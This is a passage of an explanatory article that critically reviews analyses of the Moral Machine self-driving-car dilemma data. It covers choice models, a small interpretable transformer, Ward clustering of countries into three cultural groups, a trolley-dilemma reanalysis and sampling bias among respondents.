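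The second pattern concerns children who cross illegally. In a model that adds up values, adding a man to each side of a choice between a boy and an old man changes nothing, because the two men cancel out. When the boy was crossing legally in the car's path, respondents spared his side 88 per cent of the time with or without the added men. When he was crossing illegally, adding the men lowered that share from 64 to 52 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who may not understand that they are doing wrong, but do not excuse the adult with them.

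The experiment supports this less clearly. Three of the four differences predicted for illegal crossings were significant. The fourth, 5 points for girls in the car's path, was not (p = 0.152). Seven of the eight comparisons with no predicted difference showed no significant difference. The exception was a 6-point difference for boys crossing legally in the car's path (p = 0.013). That is about as large as the differences for boys crossing illegally, 6 and 7 points, so it is doubtful that the adult matters only when the group is breaking the law.

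Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The paper's table of experimental results shows higher figures for children accompanied by an adult. For a boy crossing illegally in the car's path, it lists 71 per cent with an adult and 64 per cent without. This contradicts both the paper's text and the website's data. The column headings may be swapped, but if they are correct, the result was the opposite of the prediction. Agrawal and colleagues posted their data and analysis code, so other researchers can check.

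The third pattern appears in dilemmas about sex and fitness when there is no crossing signal. If the car is heading towards a woman or an athlete, respondents save that person at about the average of the rates for legal and illegal crossings. If it is heading towards a man or a large person, the rate is well below that average. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people deny the benefit of the doubt to those they value less, and suspect motivated reasoning. All eight of their predictions held. In the experiment, participants saved a man in the car's path 14 per cent of the time without a signal, against an average of 25 per cent for legal and illegal crossings. For a woman, the figures were 55 and 50 per cent.

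An ordinary choice model could produce the same pattern with no bias in how people interpret a missing signal. Suppose a man's side is worth 1.8 less than the woman's when there is no signal, and that crossing legally adds 1.7 while crossing illegally subtracts 1.7. The model's S-shaped curve then gives him a 14 per cent chance of being spared with no signal, 48 per cent if he crosses legally and 3 per cent if he crosses illegally. The last two average 25 per cent. For a woman whose side is worth 0.2 more than the other, the chance is 55 per cent without a signal and averages 53 per cent with one. The asymmetry arises because the curve is nearly straight around 50 per cent but bends towards the ends.

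The website's figures are more extreme, but raising the signal's effect to 2.6 reproduces all eight averages to within about two percentage points. The original choice model already had the same curve, so its errors on these dilemmas show that it was missing something. A stronger effect of the signal when the groups differ in sex or fitness would be enough to explain those errors, even if nobody was giving or denying the benefit of the doubt.

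### A transformer small enough to take apart

Agrawal and colleagues used their network only as a standard of comparison. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (February 2026), Goel, Das and Chopra instead tried to find out how a network arrives at its choices. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots. It had two layers and only 104,000 parameters.

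The network receives 23 entries for each outcome, covering the characters and circumstances such as the signal. Each entry becomes a list of 64 numbers: 32 for the type of character, 16 for how many there are and 16 for which side they are on. In each layer, two components called attention heads combine information from the entries. A final stage turns the result into a probability of preferring one outcome. The raw network's predictions were inconsistent when the two outcomes swapped places, so Goel and colleagues ran each dilemma in both orders and averaged the results.

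The study used 5.4 million answers from people who had filled in the website's survey and held back 1.7 million unique dilemmas for testing. The network predicted 77.1 per cent of the held-out answers correctly, and a slightly larger version reached 77.5 per cent.

Goel and colleagues do not compare this result with a simple choice model or with a majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always picking the more common answer. They later report a "baseline chance" of 77.7 per cent, but that is for a different test with labels derived from the network itself, so it does not show that the network does worse than chance. Without a baseline on the same dilemmas, it is unclear how much the transformer gains over a formula with a couple of dozen weights, which reached 75.6 per cent on Agrawal and colleagues' data.

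Goel and colleagues' score of 77.1 per cent does not show that their model predicts better than Agrawal and colleagues' network, which scored 76.8, because the data differed. Goel and colleagues used only answers from survey-takers, did not limit themselves to dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians, and tested on unique dilemmas. Testing on unique dilemmas probably gives more weight to dilemmas about number, which come in far more versions than those about sex. Changing the data can easily produce a difference of this size. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, an earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' work, the same design of network scored 77.4 per cent on a subset of 12,478,340 decisions.

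Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how much each character's presence on a side changed the probability that the network chose it, with group sizes held constant. Pregnant women had the largest positive effect (+0.12), followed by babies in strollers (+0.11), girls (+0.09) and boys (+0.08). Criminals had the most negative effect (−0.10), followed by old women (−0.06), cats (−0.05) and homeless people (−0.04).

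This ranking puts old women just below cats, but it does not show whom people would save in a direct choice. The website's respondents saved an old man over a dog 66 to 83 per cent of the time. Averages over artificial dilemmas can easily miss a preference that appears mainly when humans are on one side and animals on the other. That preference was the first thing Agrawal and colleagues had to add to their model.

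Goel and colleagues also claim that particular biases are located in particular layers. They scored each attention head for a given bias by multiplying the variation in its attention by the strength of its correlation with that bias. Scores for the bias against criminals were high in the first layer and very low in the second, while scores for the preference for humans over animals were high mainly in the second. They suggest that engineers could reduce the bias against criminals by adjusting a single head in the first layer. But a correlation does not show that the head causes the bias, so adjusting it might change nothing.

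They ran one test of cause and effect, an ablation, in which researchers disable part of a network and see what changes. They first estimated a weight for each character from the network's own choices, added up the weights on each side, and labelled each dilemma with the side that scored higher. The intact network agreed with these labels 92.1 per cent of the time, so most of what it does resembles simple addition. They identified 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the second layer as a circuit that computes this score. Disabling them lowered agreement by 1.2 percentage points, or about 8 per cent of the network's lead over always giving the more common label. Disabling the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

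The 45 neurons therefore contribute, but more than nine tenths of that lead remains without them. Goel and colleagues tested the ablation's effect on the overall score, not on any particular bias, and did not disable the attention heads. To support the claim about layers, they would have had to disable the first-layer head and show that this reduced the bias against criminals but not the preference for humans over animals.

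## Differences between countries, and who answered

The models trained on millions of answers treat the website's respondents as a single population. Awad and colleagues also compared respondents by country and reported that countries fall into three moral clusters. How much we can trust that result depends on the clustering method and on who in each country chose to take part.

### How 130 countries became three clusters

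Awad and colleagues kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Their samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. They calculated nine AMCEs for each country and standardized them, subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives all nine attributes equal influence, even though countries differ much more on some than on others. National AMCEs ran from about 0 to 0.09 for staying on course and from about 0.3 to 0.7 for humans over pets.

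The distance between countries *a* and *b* is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between their two lists of scores, where z(a, k) is country *a*'s score on attribute *k*:

d(a, b) = √ Σ (z(a, k) − z(b, k))²

The algorithm starts with every country in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time until only one is left. Ward's method always chooses the merger that adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters A and B, with n(A) and n(B) countries and average scores m(A) and m(B), the added spread is:

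n(A) × n(B) / (n(A) + n(B)) × |m(A) − m(B)|²

The mergers form a tree, and cutting it lower down gives more and smaller clusters. Awad and colleagues took the three large branches at the top and named them Western, Eastern and Southern.

| Cluster | Typical members | Preferences compared with the other clusters | Members that fit the name badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | stronger for staying on course | Brazil, Vietnam, Tunisia |
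| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | weaker for the young and for higher status | Macedonia |
| Southern | Latin America, France and its overseas territories | stronger for women, the fit, the young and higher status; weaker for humans over pets | Czech Republic, Hungary, Turkey |

These are mostly differences of degree. Respondents in nearly all countries favoured women, for example, but those in the Southern cluster did so more strongly. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

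The misfits are easier to see in the finer, nine-cluster division that Awad and colleagues published in their supplement. It groups Vietnam and Tunisia with Britain and the United States, and Brazil with Poland, Russia and Ukraine. The table also lists Austria in two clusters and Australia in none, presumably by mistake.

### Would any data have produced clusters?

The clustering algorithm produces groups whether or not the data contain distinct ones. Given 130 points scattered at random in a single round cloud, it would still build a tree, and cutting the tree near the top would still give three groups. Finding three clusters is therefore no evidence that countries fall into distinct types. Countries might just as well vary gradually, with the cluster boundaries drawn across a continuum.

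Awad and colleagues compared Ward's method with two other rules for merging clusters and with K-means, a method that doesn't build a tree. They used two indices of how compact and well separated the clusters were. When the number of clusters was small, K-means did better than Ward's method on one index, and a rule based on average distances did better on the other. Neither index can be used to compare three clusters with a single undivided group, because both depend on the separation between clusters.

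Their strongest check compared the nine smaller clusters with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by values measured in surveys. Labelling each cluster with its most common cultural group gives the right group for 59 per cent of countries, or 54 per cent if no two clusters can share a label. Both figures were far higher than those from 1,000 random assignments, so Moral Machine preferences do follow culture or geography to some extent. But a smooth gradient from one region to another would also do better than random assignment, and this check did not test the three large clusters.

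The Southern cluster contains many places with ties to France, so the French version of the website might have created the similarity in their answers. Awad and colleagues checked this by leaving out answers from people who had opened the written descriptions. The same three clusters appeared, with minor changes that mainly affected the countries with ties to France. Spain also clusters with its European neighbours rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America, which counts against language as the main explanation.

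They also found that countries in the same cluster have more highly correlated preferences. This adds little information, because the algorithm had grouped the countries by how similar those preferences were.

None of these checks deals with sampling error, which varies enormously between countries. A rough calculation, which is not in the *Nature* paper, shows by how much. If 101 respondents each complete one session, they answer about 202 dilemmas about age. Suppose they spare the younger group 75 per cent of the time. The AMCE moves two points for every point in this share, so its standard error is twice as large:

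2 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 202) ≈ 0.06

For the largest country, the same formula gives about 0.001. Most national AMCEs for age were between 0.4 and 0.6, so a small country with a true value of 0.50 could by chance have an estimate near 0.4 or 0.6. But the clustering treats every country's estimates as exact. A hierarchical model like Kim and colleagues' could reduce the problem by pulling uncertain national estimates towards a common average. Repeating the clustering on resampled respondents would show which countries stay in the same cluster.

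### What national preferences correlate with

Awad and colleagues found that the differences between countries correlate with cultural differences measured elsewhere, which would not be expected if they were only noise. The distance between each country's nine preferences and those of the United States had a correlation of 0.49 with its cultural distance from the United States, based on the World Values Survey. Respondents in more individualistic countries showed stronger preferences for saving more lives (0.50), for humans over pets (0.47) and for the young (0.43).

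Correlations with the rule of law, a World Bank measure of the quality of a country's legal institutions, were weaker. The correlation with the preference for sparing people who cross legally was 0.30, and that preference was 3.4 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the measure. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and the preference for women was stronger where women's health and survival were better relative to men's.

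Awad and colleagues take these correlations as evidence that the data are valid despite the self-selected sample. The correlations make pure noise an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out that different kinds of people visited the website in different countries. The supplement suggests this as an explanation for the correlation with inequality. Wealthier people are probably over-represented among respondents, especially in unequal countries, and they may be the ones favouring executives over homeless people.

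Countries are also not independent observations. Neighbours often share a language, a religion and centuries of history, so twenty Latin American countries may provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones. The reported significance tests count each country separately, which gives the correlation of 0.30 between the rule of law and sparing the lawful a p-value of 0.0008. If the countries provided only as much evidence as thirty unrelated ones, that p-value would be about 0.11, but the correlation of 0.49 with cultural distance would still be significant.

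The *Nature* supplement contains direct evidence of this dependence. Genetic distance from the United States, which Awad and colleagues use as a measure of how long ago populations separated, correlates at 0.58 with distance in Moral Machine preferences. The correlation held after they controlled for geographical distance. They suggest that populations with recent common ancestors share more of their culture and pass new norms to each other more easily, not that genes cause the preferences. If they are right, any other trait that related societies share, such as individualism or good courts, may correlate with those societies' answers without influencing them. Researchers can allow for this with a statistical model in which countries that are close together or speak related languages tend to have similar results.

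### A reanalysis of the trolley questions

Other data from the same website show how much these modelling choices can matter. The Moral Machine also had a "Classic" mode with three older dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one worker. In Loop, the diverted trolley will also kill one worker, whose body will stop it from reaching the five. In Footbridge, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it.

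In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, using only countries where at least 200 had answered all three dilemmas. In every country, respondents accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge. The national averages were 81 per cent for Switch, 72 for Loop and 51 for Footbridge.

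The paper's main explanation for differences between countries was relational mobility, meaning how freely people can change friends and partners. Earlier experiments had found that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save several. Where relationships are hard to replace, losing someone's trust does more harm, so people may avoid expressing such a view or even holding it. Among the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, its correlation with accepting the sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The correlations remained after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity. Asian countries accounted for most of the effect, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.95, but the reported p-values imply only six of them were included.

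Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2020) reanalysed 182,780 of the answers and published the results as a letter in the same journal. Relational mobility predicted answers to Footbridge more strongly than before, but no longer predicted answers to Switch or Loop. They suggested that only the Footbridge sacrifice risks social disapproval.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to Claessens et al*, conceded that this might be right. Every experiment they knew of in which a sacrifice damaged someone's reputation had used Footbridge or something comparable, such as killing a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a hidden group. Two studies that used only Switch had found no damage, but their participants were all North American. Nobody seemed to have tested Loop. They also pointed out a gap in the new account, which would need some other cultural trait to explain why countries differ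 on Switch and Loop.

Awad and colleagues describe the two analyses as distant points in a "multiverse" of possible ones. One difference is that Claessens and colleagues included countries with fewer than 200 participants. The analyses differ in many other respects, so we can't tell from the exchange which change removed the links. Still, correlations above 0.5, even with controls for the obvious alternative explanations, can disappear under another reasonable model.

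Later evidence also counts against the broader theory. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* (2022) found that relational mobility was unrelated to how people judge four kinds of misconduct: claiming benefits one is not entitled to, dodging fares, cheating on taxes and taking bribes. If low mobility made people wary of any opinion that looks untrustworthy, one might expect them to judge these acts more harshly.

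Nobody appears to have published a comparable reanalysis of the car dilemmas. The country correlations in the *Nature* paper come from similarly simple models, and several are weaker than the two that disappeared on reanalysis.

### Who answered

Demographic details are known only for the 492,921 respondents to the car dilemmas who completed the survey. About 70 per cent of them were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The trolley sample was similar, with young, college-educated men making up an estimated third. Language probably added to the skew. The car dilemmas were available only in English for the first few months, so early respondents in Japan or Brazil had to be comfortable using an English website. Translations into nine other languages followed between November 2016 and March 2017.

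An unbalanced sample distorts an average only if the over-represented groups answer differently. Awad and colleagues estimated the effects of all six survey traits together and found that each was below 0.1. They report some of these as fractions of a percentage point, but their regression codes each choice as 0 or 1, so an effect of 0.06 should mean six percentage points. On that reading, men were six points less likely than women to spare female characters. Respondents one standard deviation more religious were nine points more likely to spare humans over pets and eight points less likely to spare the lawful.

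The paper calls these effects too small to matter to policymakers, which is debatable. A six-point difference in the probability of sparing women equals 0.12 in the AMCE, and countries' AMCEs for this preference range only from about 0 to 0.3. However, correcting the overall sex ratio by raising women's share of respondents from 28 to 50 per cent would move the AMCE by less than 0.03 (about 0.22 × 0.12).

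Correcting for one trait at a time misses combinations, such as the surplus of young men who aren't religious. Awad and colleagues therefore reweighted the United States sample to match the country's population, a method called post-stratification. They divided people into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education and compared each cell's share of their survey-takers with its share in a census dataset of 15 million records. If a cell held 1 per cent of the sample but 3 per cent of the population, each of its answers counted three times. Twenty cells, covering less than 4 per cent of the population, had no respondents, so they were dropped. The reweighting noticeably changed only the preference for pedestrians over passengers, and the five strongest effects kept their order.

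Post-stratification assumes that the people who took part resemble those in the same demographic group who did not. A 70-year-old woman with little schooling who finds a viral game, finishes it and fills in the survey may differ from most women of her age and education. Giving her answers more weight would not correct for that difference. The weights also did not adjust for politics, religion or interest in technology.

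Bigman and Gray independently obtained forced-choice results close to the Moral Machine's, even though their American and British samples were more representative. Along with the reweighting, this suggests that the skew had little effect on the main averages, at least in those two countries.

Comparisons between countries are harder to defend. If the website attracted a fairly broad public in one country and mostly wealthy, English-speaking students in another, some of the apparent cultural difference would come from who answered. Checking this would require reweighting the responses country by country, and Awad and colleagues note that the other 129 countries would each need their own population data. The worldwide average also depends on how countries are weighted, and it gives most weight to those with many visitors. Counting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much weight as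 India, while weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate.

Awad and colleagues defend the sample as close to the tech-savvy people most likely to buy self-driving cars first. That group is reasonable to study for predicting sales, but rules for these cars concern a much wider public, including pedestrians who could be hit by one.

### What later work inherits

The three cluster names also appear in research beyond the car dilemmas. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), a study whose plan was reviewed before data collection, groups its countries as Eastern, Southern and Western. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026) instead fits a separate set of moral weights for each of 137 countries. This avoids doubtful cluster boundaries but does not make a country's respondents more representative. Weights for countries with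 few respondents also need margins of error before anyone compares them with other countries' weights.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 score language models by their distance from the human AMCEs. A short distance shows that a model's choices resemble the website's averages, which may not be desirable. Germany's official ethics rules for automated driving, issued in 2017, prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. A language model that followed them would have an AMCE of about 0 for age. The human figure is 0.49, so following the rules would worsen the model's score.
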